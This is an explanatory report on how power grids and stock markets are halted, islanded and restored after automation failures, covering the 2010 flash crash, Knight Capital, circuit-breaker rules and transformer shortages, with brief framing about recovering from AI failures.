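# Trading halts, grid islanding and manual restoration as protection against irreversible infrastructure failure

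## How infrastructure failures become irreversible

Power grids and financial markets depend on automation, and their operators keep procedures for when it fails. An exchange can temporarily halt trading. A grid operator can separate part of a damaged network and run it on its own generation, which engineers call islanding. Crews can drive to the equipment and work it by hand, and operators can restart a dead grid one power station at a time. The people, equipment and steps that restore a failed system make up its recovery path.

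One argument about artificial intelligence is that society would recover from a civilian AI failure, because people can halt a market and restart a grid. The claim about markets comes from a contrast with war. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that exchanges can halt trading when prices move too violently, while warfare has no equivalent way to pause. He had drawn the same contrast in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law also assumes that halts work in markets, but it is more hopeful about war. It suggests that armed forces could copy the automatic halts that US stock markets adopted after the flash crash of 2010, when interacting trading algorithms set off a collapse in prices.

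Power grids need a separate defence from markets because stopping affects the two systems differently. A trading halt leaves the shares, computers and traders in place. Stopping a whole grid is itself a blackout, and everything that depends on electricity then has to run on its reserves.

### How a power grid works

Power stations send electricity over long distances at high voltage because the wires then lose less of it as heat. Transformers raise the voltage at the power station and lower it near the customers. They stand in substations, where lines meet. Substations also contain breakers, which are switches that connect or disconnect a line, a transformer or a generator.

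The wires store almost no energy, so generation has to match demand at every instant. Frequency shows whether it does. Alternating current reverses direction and back 50 times a second in Europe (50 hertz) and 60 times in North America, and the generators in conventional power stations spin in step with it. If customers draw more power than the stations produce, the difference comes out of the motion of the spinning machines. They slow down, and the frequency falls at an initial rate of

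$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0}{2H}\cdot\frac{\Delta P}{P}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P/P$ is the shortfall as a share of the grid's generating capacity, and $H$ is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply their full output. Take a 50-hertz grid with an $H$ of five seconds that suddenly loses a tenth of its supply. The frequency drops by half a hertz every second. Grids in continental Europe begin automatic load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers so that demand matches the generation left, at 49 hertz. If nothing else responded, this grid would get there in two seconds.

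Even during manual recovery, automatic controls balance the grid because people cannot react fast enough. These controls adjust the generators' output, while protective relays respond to emergencies. A relay measures current, voltage or frequency and opens a breaker when the reading passes a limit. This keeps equipment from burning out, but each relay acts on conditions at its own location, and protecting one machine can harm the grid as a whole. Disconnecting an overloaded line shifts its power onto neighbouring lines, and disconnecting a generator worsens a power shortage. Blackouts cascade when these effects cause more relays to disconnect equipment.

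Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, varies more from place to place than frequency does. Operators keep it within limits by having generators and other devices supply or absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields and does no net work. Relays also disconnect equipment when voltage rises too high, because high voltage can break down insulation.

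Operators monitor the grid from a control room through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from distant substations and sends commands back to them. If SCADA fails, a person at the substation can still operate the breakers, as crews in Ukraine did after an attack in 2015. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, similarly divide the work between people and AI. They leave millisecond balancing to full automation because humans are too slow, and require human approval before any step that restores service.

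### How an electronic market works

For each share, an exchange keeps an order book that lists the price and quantity of every offer to buy (a bid) and every offer to sell (an ask). A trade happens when a buyer and a seller agree on a price. Market makers are firms that post bids and asks at the same time and earn the small difference between them. Their orders are why someone who wants to sell can usually do so at once.

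A share's price can collapse when market makers withdraw their orders. Suppose a market maker has just pulled out, leaving only bids for 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.95 and 100 at $6.00. An order to sell 300 shares at any price uses up all three bids, and the last trade takes place at $6.00 although nothing about the company has changed. Trading algorithms, the programs that place and cancel most orders, may respond to the new price by selling more within milliseconds, too quickly for a person to step in. A halt breaks this loop by stopping the matching of orders while people examine the order book.

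A market mainly has to preserve information, above all the record of who owns what and who owes whom. In the United States, buyers must pay for shares and sellers must deliver them one business day after the trade. A pause of a few minutes therefore does little harm, but one that runs into the following days leaves firms with obligations coming due and no market in which to raise the cash.

### What a failure can destroy

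A failure is reversible if the recovery path can return the system to service and the only lasting loss is time and money. It is irreversible to the extent that it destroys something the recovery path cannot restore before the people who depend on the system suffer lasting harm. The definition includes a time limit because a factory can eventually replace almost any machine, but a hospital with three days of fuel may run out before the replacement arrives.

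Most failures are reversible. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) describes how a fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for hours in November 2026 before they resumed. Short power cuts are similar. Figures that a US National Academies committee collected in *Strategies for Reducing the Harmful Consequences from Loss of Grid Power* put the average loss to a medium or large business at about $39,000 for a four-hour interruption, $84,000 for eight hours and $165,000 for sixteen, or roughly $10,000 an hour in each case. The figures stop at sixteen hours, and the committee found essentially no systematic research on longer interruptions. Applying the same hourly rate to a two-week blackout would assume that nothing new breaks during that time, which is disputed.

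A failure most clearly becomes irreversible when it physically destroys equipment. According to the National Academies' *Restoring Grid Function After a Major Disruption*, recovery from a cascading blackout can be fairly quick and straightforward if no major component has been damaged. In 1998 the four main cables into downtown Auckland, New Zealand, failed in rapid succession, and the district went without nearly all grid service for five weeks. Faulty automation could do comparable harm by overloading equipment while protective relays are disabled or wrongly set, or by closing a breaker when a generator is out of step with the grid, which can wreck the generator.

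Large power transformers are especially hard to replace. One can weigh 400 tons and stand as tall as a two-storey house, and manufacturers build each to order for its site, so there is seldom a spare, according to Fortune's *America's grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). Only one US mill makes the special steel for their cores. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft from the council that advises the US president on infrastructure, cites an average wait of about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, and one US factory was quoting five years. EE Power's *transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows* reports that by mid-2025 the average was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1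 trillion*, describes a rise from a lower starting point, six months, to more than two years.

These waits are for routine orders in normal times. A utility might get priority in an emergency, but factories have no spare capacity to replace dozens of units ruined at once. The waits also look unlikely to shorten soon. Tuddenham describes a Johns Hopkins University study which projects that by 2030 the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers if electricity demand stays high, and about 25% short if trade is also disrupted. If demand grows only modestly, supply would be sufficient. The study also recommends more standardised designs, so that one transformer could replace another. This would help recovery more directly than extra factories would, because a utility could borrow a neighbour's unit.

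Infrastructure can also lose the records it depends on. A grid needs its relay settings and the computer model of its network, and a market needs its ledger of trades. Data is easy to copy, so corruption can be reversed from a clean backup. But if the corruption is slow and nobody notices, each new backup contains the error. In a market, honest traders also keep trading on the basis of the false entries, so undoing one trade means undoing others made in good faith.

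A power outage can cause deaths, which are fully irreversible, even while the grid itself is intact. Some patients at home depend on powered medical equipment, and the National Academies committee lists burns, fires and carbon monoxide poisoning among the continuing hazards of backup generators.

Finally, a failure can destroy the ability to recover. Recovery depends on the telephones that crews use, fuel for their trucks, spare parts, and the operators' skill, which fades if automation leaves them nothing to practise on. Losing the ability to recover can make any of the other losses lasting. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a state in which an AI system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert the outcome. By this definition, even a very expensive accident is not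 a loss of control if a working recovery path remains.

### The four tasks of recovery and their deadlines

To restore a failed system, operators must stop the process causing the harm, separate the damaged part from the healthy part, run by hand whatever cannot wait, and restart the rest. They must do each of these before a limited resource runs out.

Stopping has the shortest deadline because it depends on how fast the failure moves. The deadline is milliseconds in a market and seconds in a grid, so rules and relays do the stopping and people only set the limits beforehand. Separation has to happen before the failure spreads to the next network. Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and communications as the hubs through which a failure in one kind of infrastructure escalates into the others, so a late separation may have to isolate several systems instead of one.

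Manual operation can last only as long as stored supplies do, and many of those supplies are small. Most telecommunications sites have four to eight hours of battery power, according to the engineering blog Practical Engineering (2022), and critical ones often have a generator with fuel for a day or two, or somewhat more. Water towers and tanks can drain within hours once the pumps stop. Sewage works can often store several days' flow. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2023) includes three days of fuel in the lowest of its resilience levels for critical sites.

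Backup generators can also fail before a three-day tank of fuel runs out. The National Academies committee cites an estimate that 1% of the diesel generators at nuclear plants fail to start and 15% fail after 24 hours of continuous running. Hospital generators, which get much less maintenance, fail to start ten times as often. Refuelling is even harder, because refineries, transport and payments also need electricity. DomPrep, a publication for emergency managers, expects most backup generators to run out of fuel within a week of a large grid failure, and probably sooner.

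Restarting a grid draws on the same reserves that run down during a blackout. Most power stations need outside electricity before they can generate any. If a neighbouring grid still has power, operators can bring it in from the edges of the blackout. If not, they need a black start, which begins with the few generators that can start without outside power. Substation batteries have to last until power arrives, because they run the relays and the mechanisms that open and close the breakers. Gas-fired stations also need pressure in the pipelines, and some of the compressors that maintain it run on electricity.

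A 2018 NIAC study of catastrophic outages, cited by Skinner, found that planners still knew too little about how long different services could operate without power, or how much they depend on one another. A hospital might be among the first to get electricity back and still be unable to open because its water and sewers were off. Computerisation has also shortened the time some services can run without power. *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (National Academies, 2012) points out that telephones once drew their power from the same lines that carried the voice, so they could keep working through a local power cut.

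### An outage that outlasts its batteries

This example, in which every number except the battery life is invented, shows how missing one deadline moves the others. To restore power to a region after a blackout, crews must carry out 60 switching steps one after another. Each step takes ten minutes when they coordinate with the control room by mobile phone, so the whole job takes ten hours. The phone masts' batteries last only eight hours, so the crews lose phone contact before they finish.

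If the crews start at once, they finish 48 steps before the phones stop working. After that, someone has to drive between sites with instructions, so each step takes an hour. The remaining 12 steps take 12 hours, and the power is back after 20 hours instead of 10.

If the operators spend the first four hours working out what went wrong, the crews have finished only 24 steps when the phones stop working. The other 36 steps take 36 hours, so the outage lasts 44 hours. The four-hour delay lengthens the outage by a full day. By the end, many of the generators at hospitals and telephone exchanges have been running for more than 24 hours, the point after which their estimated risk of failure becomes high.

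The outcome in this example depends heavily on whether the phones work. Some utilities fit their repair trucks with generators and communications equipment so crews can keep in touch when the public network is down. With those trucks, the crews that started four hours late would finish in hour 14.

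## Halting a market: triggers and cut-offs since 2010

Most of the rules that now halt US share trading are a response to the crash of 6 May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour, too fast for officials to decide anything. Exchanges have since added halts for single stocks and revised those for the whole market, and regulators have made brokers limit their own trading programs.

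### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The collapse began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders use it to bet on the whole market or to hedge against a fall. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, published a joint report in September 2010. It puts the start at 2:32 p.m. in New York, when a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought contracts and resold them within seconds, often to one another. Their trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

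Between 2:41 and 2:45 the E-mini fell about 3%. According to the CFTC's *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference*, investors who hold positions overnight bought only about 50,000 contracts during the episode. That left 30,000 for traders willing to hold them for more than a few seconds, who would buy only at much lower prices.

The worst moment came at 2:45:28, when the E-mini fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in half a second on the sale of only 1,100 contracts. Donohue (2010), chief executive of CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, described the fall to regulators in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue*. The last six points took five milliseconds and came from stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. Each stop order that executes can push the price down to the level of the next one. CME's computers, which monitor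 the market for such cascades, stopped matching orders for five seconds but still accepted new ones. The E-mini reopened at 1,056.75, just above its low of 1,056, and gained more than 40 points in three minutes.

Many individual stocks kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and in the consulting company Accenture at 2:46:10. Other exchanges had no matching rule, so orders went to them, where there were fewer buyers. At 2:47:54 someone sold Accenture shares, which had traded at about $40 that afternoon, for one cent each. Market makers had to post bids at all times but could choose the price, and some posted bids of one cent that they never expected anyone to accept. Most prices had recovered by 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

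No market-wide halt took effect. Halts then depended on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, and by that hour only a 20% fall would have triggered one. The Dow fell by just under 10%.

Donohue credited the five-second pause with the recovery. He was defending his own exchange's system, and the timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a pause that starts only during a violent drop will often occur near the bottom anyway. An advisory committee to the two regulators also thought the pause had worked well, but its members warned that five seconds could be too short if real news were moving the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

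### Pauses and price bands for single stocks

CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the first new rule, which the SEC approved in June, within weeks of the crash. It paused trading for five minutes in any covered stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. At first it covered only companies in the S&P 500. The exchange that listed the stock declared the pause and every other venue had to follow, so orders could no longer move to an exchange that was still open. But only a completed trade could trigger the pause, so the bad trade had to happen first, and a single mistaken trade could pause a healthy stock.

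The exchanges replaced these pauses with a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down, which forbids trades too far from the recent price. The SEC approved it as a trial in 2012 and permanently in 2019. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the current rules, which apply from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Each stock has a lower and an upper limit:

$$\text{limits} = R \times (1 \pm p)$$

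Here $R$ is the reference price, the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only when the new average differs from the current $R$ by at least 1%. The width $p$ is 5% for most large companies and for heavily traded funds (Tier 1), and 10% for nearly everything else. Shares priced at $3 or less have wider limits. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the widths double for Tier 1 and for these low-priced shares.

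The thin order book in the previous section had bids for 100 shares at $10.00, 100 at $9.95 and 100 at $6.00. If the stock is in Tier 1 and its reference price is $10.00, trades can take place only between $9.50 and $10.50. An order to sell 300 shares fills the first two bids and then stops, because $6.00 is below the lower limit. If the exchange leaves the last 100 shares on offer at $9.50, the best offer in the market equals the lower limit, and the stock enters a "limit state". If a buyer takes the shares or the seller withdraws them within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, trading in the stock pauses everywhere for five minutes.

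In 2025 the LULD Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses a day. Only about 11 pauses occurred for every 100 limit states, so someone usually bought or the seller withdrew within 15 seconds. Ordinary company shares outside Tier 1 and priced at $3 or more made up 41% of the securities covered but about 65% of the pauses. The committee concluded that the band widths need no adjustment. Its evidence is mostly counts of how often the rules were triggered, which cannot show whether prices were better afterwards.

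The limits restrict how fast a price can fall but not how far. If a Tier 1 share falls steadily by 4% every five minutes, the reference price, which is a five-minute average, falls too, and the share price never gets 5% below it. The share loses 39% of its value in an hour without triggering a pause.

### Market-wide halts

A slow fall can trigger a market-wide halt because the decline is measured from a fixed point, the previous day's close of the S&P 500. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges with advice from large trading firms, describes three thresholds. The exchanges introduced them as a trial in 2012, and the SEC made them permanent in 2022. The table applies them to a trading day that follows a close of 7,000.

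| Fall from previous close | Index level | First reached before 3:25 p.m. | First reached at 3:25 p.m. or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 6,090 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | 5,600 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. If the index touches 6,510 at 11:00, trading stops until 11:15, and the index then has to fall to 6,090 to halt trading again. A fall to 6,090 at 3:30 would not halt trading, and only a further drop to 5,600 would close the market.

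Market-wide halts cover shares and share options on every US exchange, and CME also halts its index futures. On 6 May 2010 the S&P 500 fell more than 8% at its lowest point, so the current rules would have halted the whole market that afternoon. They have triggered halts on four days, all in March 2020.

### Cutting off one firm

Price triggers can miss a runaway program if its trades are spread over many stocks. Regulators therefore also require cut-offs inside the firms that send the orders. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, applies to every broker with direct access to an exchange. The broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset limit on credit or capital. It must also block orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones. The chief executive must certify each year that these controls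 comply with the rule.

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, was subject to this rule when it lost control of a program on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Knight's software divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In 2005 programmers moved the function that stopped Power Peg once the customer's order was complete, and nobody tested the code again. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the old setting for switching Power Peg on, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, so the old code remained there.

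When trading opened, that server began sending orders continuously. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other companies without owning them, and would have to buy them back. Unwinding these positions cost Knight more than $460 million.

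Knight's staff had a chance to stop the faulty trading. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but the recipients did not generally read messages of that type. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Nothing connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect, and its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those too.

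An automatic cut-off would have been far faster. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so a $2 million limit that blocked new orders would have acted in about a second. Market-wide halts could not have helped, because Knight's purchases nearly balanced its sales, so its trading would have had little effect on an index. In 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, but a move spread over 45 minutes would not necessarily trigger a rule that measures price changes over five minutes. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under the market access rule.

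Exchanges can also cut off a firm with a kill switch, which cancels the firm's waiting orders and rejects new ones. Depending on the exchange, the firm or an official can operate it by hand, or the firm can set a level of exposure at which it acts automatically. A kill switch still works when the firm's own controls have failed. But each exchange sees only the orders sent to it, so a firm trading on a dozen exchanges could stay below the limit on each while its total exposure is far too high. A kill switch can also harm a firm that is behaving properly. A market maker that loses access halfway through a hedge is left with a position it cannot sell, and other traders can no longer sell to it.

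### Choosing the trigger, the venues and the threshold

An automatic trigger acts in time but cannot distinguish a faulty program from real news. If a drug company announces that its main product has failed, its shares should fall by more than 5%, and a pause only delays the new price. People can make that distinction, but they take longer. Limit Up-Limit Down leaves a small part of the decision to them. If the best bid drops below the lower limit while the best offer stays inside the limits, the listing exchange may, but need not, pause the stock. This situation arose more than a million times in 2025, usually because traders were quoting cautiously rather than because anything was wrong. An automatic pause each time would have made many smaller stocks almost impossible to trade.

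A halt on a single exchange works if nobody can trade the same thing elsewhere. CME could pause the E-mini alone because the contract trades only there, whereas the New York Stock Exchange's slowdowns sent orders to other exchanges. Stopping every venue solves this problem but prevents investors from selling, even if they need cash. It also makes every exchange depend on the same data. The MWCB Working Group recommended that a separate organisation calculate a second copy of the S&P 500, because an error in the index could halt the market or prevent a halt.

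Pausing only some stocks creates a different problem. Donohue pointed out that index funds and futures can keep trading while several of the index's companies are paused. Traders then have to price the index without current prices for all its parts. In 2010 the 50 largest companies made up roughly half of the S&P 500's value, so pausing a few of them could make the index much harder to price.

The exchanges have tried both narrow and wide thresholds. The first market-wide halts, adopted in 1988 after the October 1987 crash, were set to take effect when the Dow fell by a fixed number of points. As share prices rose over the next decade, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the thresholds, but they were still too narrow. On 27 October 1997 the halts took effect for the first time and closed the market early after a fall of about 7%. The exchanges then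 switched to falls of 10%, 20% and 30%, which were too wide to halt trading in the flash crash. The present thresholds lie between the two. After March 2020 the MWCB Working Group considered lowering the first one to 5% but decided against it, citing earlier experience with triggers that were too low. A narrow threshold also makes it easier to set off a halt on purpose.

### Trading through the night

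According to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), US exchanges were due to begin overnight trading late on Sunday 6 December 2026, mostly to serve overseas investors. Fewer people trade at night, so a single large order can move a price further, yet the protections are looser than during the day.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price limits that stay fixed from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The exchanges compare the official close with the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. For most securities, the lower limit is 20% below the lower of these prices and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. The exchanges chose 20% because private overnight trading systems already use it.

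For shares that closed at $1 or more, each limit must also be at least $3 away from the reference price. If the share in the earlier example closes at $10.00 and is still at $10.00 at 7:45, it can fall to $7.00 overnight, compared with $9.50 during the day. Shares still cannot trade at the $6.00 bid, but the permitted fall is six times as large. A share at $3 or less has no effective lower limit, since $3 below its price is zero or less.

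Reaching a limit at night does not pause the stock, but the listing exchange can halt it if, for example, orders keep arriving outside the limits. A halted stock stays closed until the overnight session ends. The SEC accepted this delay because more buyers and sellers are likely to be present when trading resumes. But someone at the exchange has to decide to call the halt, and that may be slow. Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop a program on their own servers during a working morning. The exchanges describe the rules as a first phase and plan to revise them after collecting data.

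CME has stricter limits on the E-mini. Since October 2020, it has forbidden overnight trades beyond a 7% move and applied a moving limit of 3.5%. In an overnight panic, the futures could therefore reach their limit while individual stocks could still fall much further.

Neither set of share-price limits applies between 4 a.m. and 9:30 a.m. The exchanges exempted those hours because many companies publish their results then and prices must be able to adjust. The 7% and 13% market-wide halts also start only at 9:30.

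## Reopening a market and judging whether the halt helped

By the end of a halt, the last traded price is out of date and buy and sell orders have piled up. The exchange has to find a new price before normal trading can resume, and sometimes it also has to undo trades made at absurd prices. Exchanges have become better at both since 2010. It is much less certain that halts calm a falling market, because traders who expect one may sell sooner.

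### The reopening auction

During a halt, an exchange stops matching orders but usually keeps accepting new ones. Bids can then rise above asks, whereas in ordinary trading such orders match at once. Connault (2020), writing for the exchange IEX, looked at a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 just before trading in the fund resumed on 9 March 2020. The highest bid was $205 and the lowest ask was $187, with about 25,000 shares on each side ready to trade at $193.

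The exchange that lists the stock clears this backlog with an auction. All trades take place at the single price at which the most shares change hands. The $10 stock from the previous section paused at its lower limit of $9.50. Suppose buyers now want 200 shares at up to $9.60, 300 at up to $9.40 and 400 at up to $9.20. Sellers offer 200 shares at any price, 300 at $9.40 or more and 300 at $9.60 or more.

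| Auction price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.60 | 200 | 800 | 200 |
| $9.40 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| $9.20 | 900 | 200 | 200 |

The stock reopens at $9.40 if that price is within a permitted range, or collar. Under rules the SEC approved in 2017, the collar for a stock that paused at its lower limit runs from 5% below that limit to the old upper limit, here from $9.02 to $10.50. If the auction price would fall outside the collar, or if orders to sell at any price would go unfilled, the exchange extends the pause by five minutes and lowers the bottom of the collar by roughly another 5%. A price of $8.80 would need one extension. The collar therefore slows a collapse and gives buyers time to arrive, but does not set a minimum price.

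Other exchanges generally wait until the listing exchange has reopened the stock. After a market-wide halt, CME reopens its index futures five minutes before shares can trade, a sequence it adopted in October 2020 to give traders a price for the market as a whole. Connault found that the public data feed carries almost no updates during a market-wide halt, so people who rely on it cannot watch the new price form. The exchanges' own feeds keep most of their usual detail.

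### Cancelling trades

After the market closed on 6 May 2010, the exchanges and FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, cancelled the worst trades of the flash crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all at prices more than 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Many other trades at very low prices stood. If a share was worth $40 at 2:40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $15 but not one at $17, although the second seller also lost more than half the share's value.

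Cancellation can also hurt buyers. Suppose a trader bought that share at $15 and resold it at $30 a minute later. Cancelling only the purchase leaves the trader owing a share they do not have. The exchanges chose the 60% line after the crash, so nobody buying that afternoon could know which trades would be cancelled. Traders who fear cancellation have a reason to stop buying during a crash, when buyers are most needed.

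The first single-stock pauses came only after a bad trade, so exchanges still relied on cancelling trades. The first pause, in June 2010, followed a jump in Washington Post shares from $460 to $919.18, according to Fortune's *Circuit breakers yes but how about the market breakers* (2010), and the exchange then cancelled the trades. That September, the SEC approved trial rules that gave exchanges less discretion over which trades to cancel.

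Limit Up-Limit Down made most cancellations unnecessary by blocking bad trades. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) therefore lets almost every trade inside the price limits stand during regular trading hours. An exchange can still review a trade if its technical fault let the trade through outside the limits or after a halt had begun. It can also review a trade if the reference price was wrong, for example after a stock split, or if the security has no price limits. Officials keep wider powers to cancel trades made before 9:30 a.m. and after 4 p.m.

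### August 2015: pauses that kept repeating

On 24 August 2015, after a global sell-off, US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these pauses were in just 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. Market makers value a fund from the prices of the shares it holds. That morning, nearly half of those shares did not start trading on the New York Stock Exchange at the opening, so market makers had to guess what the funds were worth.

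Missing prices cannot be the whole explanation, because the fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently even though every Nasdaq-listed stock opened on time. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) compared the funds that paused with those that did not. The quarter of funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. Funds in the quarter with the largest loss of waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as those in the quarter with the smallest loss. The funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that moved with it least, perhaps because investors rushing to leave the market sell those funds first.

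ICI, the fund companies' trade association, said the pauses themselves worked, but the exchanges reopened securities in different ways. NYSE Arca held an auction and kept the reopening price within a set range of the last price, called a collar. A collar can delay a recovery. Suppose panic selling has taken a fund from $50 to $35, and the collar lets it reopen at most 10% higher. It can reopen at only $38.50, even if every buyer and seller now agrees it is worth $48. When trading resumes, the price quickly hits its upper limit and the fund pauses again. The auction rules approved in 2017 ease this problem by widening the collar each time the pause is extended.

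### China, January 2016

China introduced market-wide halts on the first trading day of 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day.

The first halt came at about 1:13 p.m. on 4 January, the day the rule took effect, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, report that the index reached the 7% threshold seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it passed both thresholds again, and the trading day lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

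The second threshold was probably too close to the first. Anyone who still held shares when trading resumed on 4 January knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. Similarly, in New York on 27 October 1997, trading resumed at 3:06 p.m. after the first halt, and within 24 minutes the Dow had fallen to the level that closed the market. The MWCB Working Group notes that some people at the time believed the closeness of the two thresholds, and the early close triggered by the second, may have added to the selling.

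In the model in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, a tight limit can also encourage traders to sell early, because it caps how much they can lose by doing so. These traders sell early because they fear they will need cash later. If that risk is small, a loose limit would deter most of them. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the two days of halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices.

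### The magnet effect

The "magnet effect" is the tendency of prices to fall faster as a halt approaches. In Chen, Petukhov and Wang's model, the effect occurs even though no trader panics.

The model covers one trading day, one stock and two investors who disagree about what the stock will be worth. The optimist borrows from the pessimist to buy extra stock. Without halts, the price $S$ lies between the values that the two investors put on the stock:

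$$\frac{1}{S} = \frac{w_A}{S_A} + \frac{w_B}{S_B}$$

Here $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the optimist's and the pessimist's valuations, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are their shares of total wealth. If the optimist owns 90% of the wealth and values the stock at $100, while the pessimist values it at $98, the price is about $99.80.

If a rule now closes the market for the rest of the day once the price has fallen 5%, an investor who still holds stock bought with borrowed money cannot sell it, whatever news arrives, and could lose everything. The optimist therefore sells that stock before the closure to avoid being in debt when it happens. The pessimist is the only possible buyer, so the price must drop to $98, however little of the wealth the pessimist owns. The optimist foresees this and starts selling before the threshold. Each piece of bad news then moves the price further than it otherwise would.

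With realistic settings, the rule has a small effect on the price level but a large effect on volatility, the typical size of price movements. A quarter of the way through the day, the rule lowers the price by at most 1.2%, but volatility at the threshold reaches 6%, almost twice its level without the rule. Three quarters of the way through, volatility reaches 4.5%, compared with 3% without the rule. The rule makes daily price swings of more than 6.5% rarer and swings between 4.5% and 6.5% more common.

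The effect is stronger when the pessimist is poorer. If the two investors in the example had equal wealth, the price would start at about $98.99 and need to fall only $0.99 to reach $98, instead of $1.80. The model also implies that regulators who set a threshold using past data will underestimate how often the market reaches it, because the data come from a time when nobody was selling to get ahead of a halt.

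The model describes China's 7% rule or the 20% rule in the United States better than a 15-minute pause, because its closure lasts all day. It also leaves out the problems a halt is meant to fix, such as faulty programs and market makers who withdraw. It can therefore show the harm halts do, but not whether their benefits are larger. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the paper, concludes that a halt can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much of their trading shares out risk and how much is irrational speculation.

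The same team tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. They measured the market's distance from the next threshold at each moment, as Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the distance shrank, trading increased and volatility rose at an accelerating rate, as the model predicts. But markets usually become more volatile during a large fall, with or without halts. Observations close to the threshold are also scarce. Between 2013, when the present system began, and the MWCB Working Group's report in 2021, the S&P 500 fell at least 6% on only five days, all between 9 and 18 March 2020.

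Evidence from other markets is divided. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites research that found a magnet effect in Korean shares, and research that found the opposite in US Treasury bond futures, where prices tended to turn back near the limit.

### Four halts in March 2020

As the coronavirus spread, the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020. It never reached 13%.

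| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

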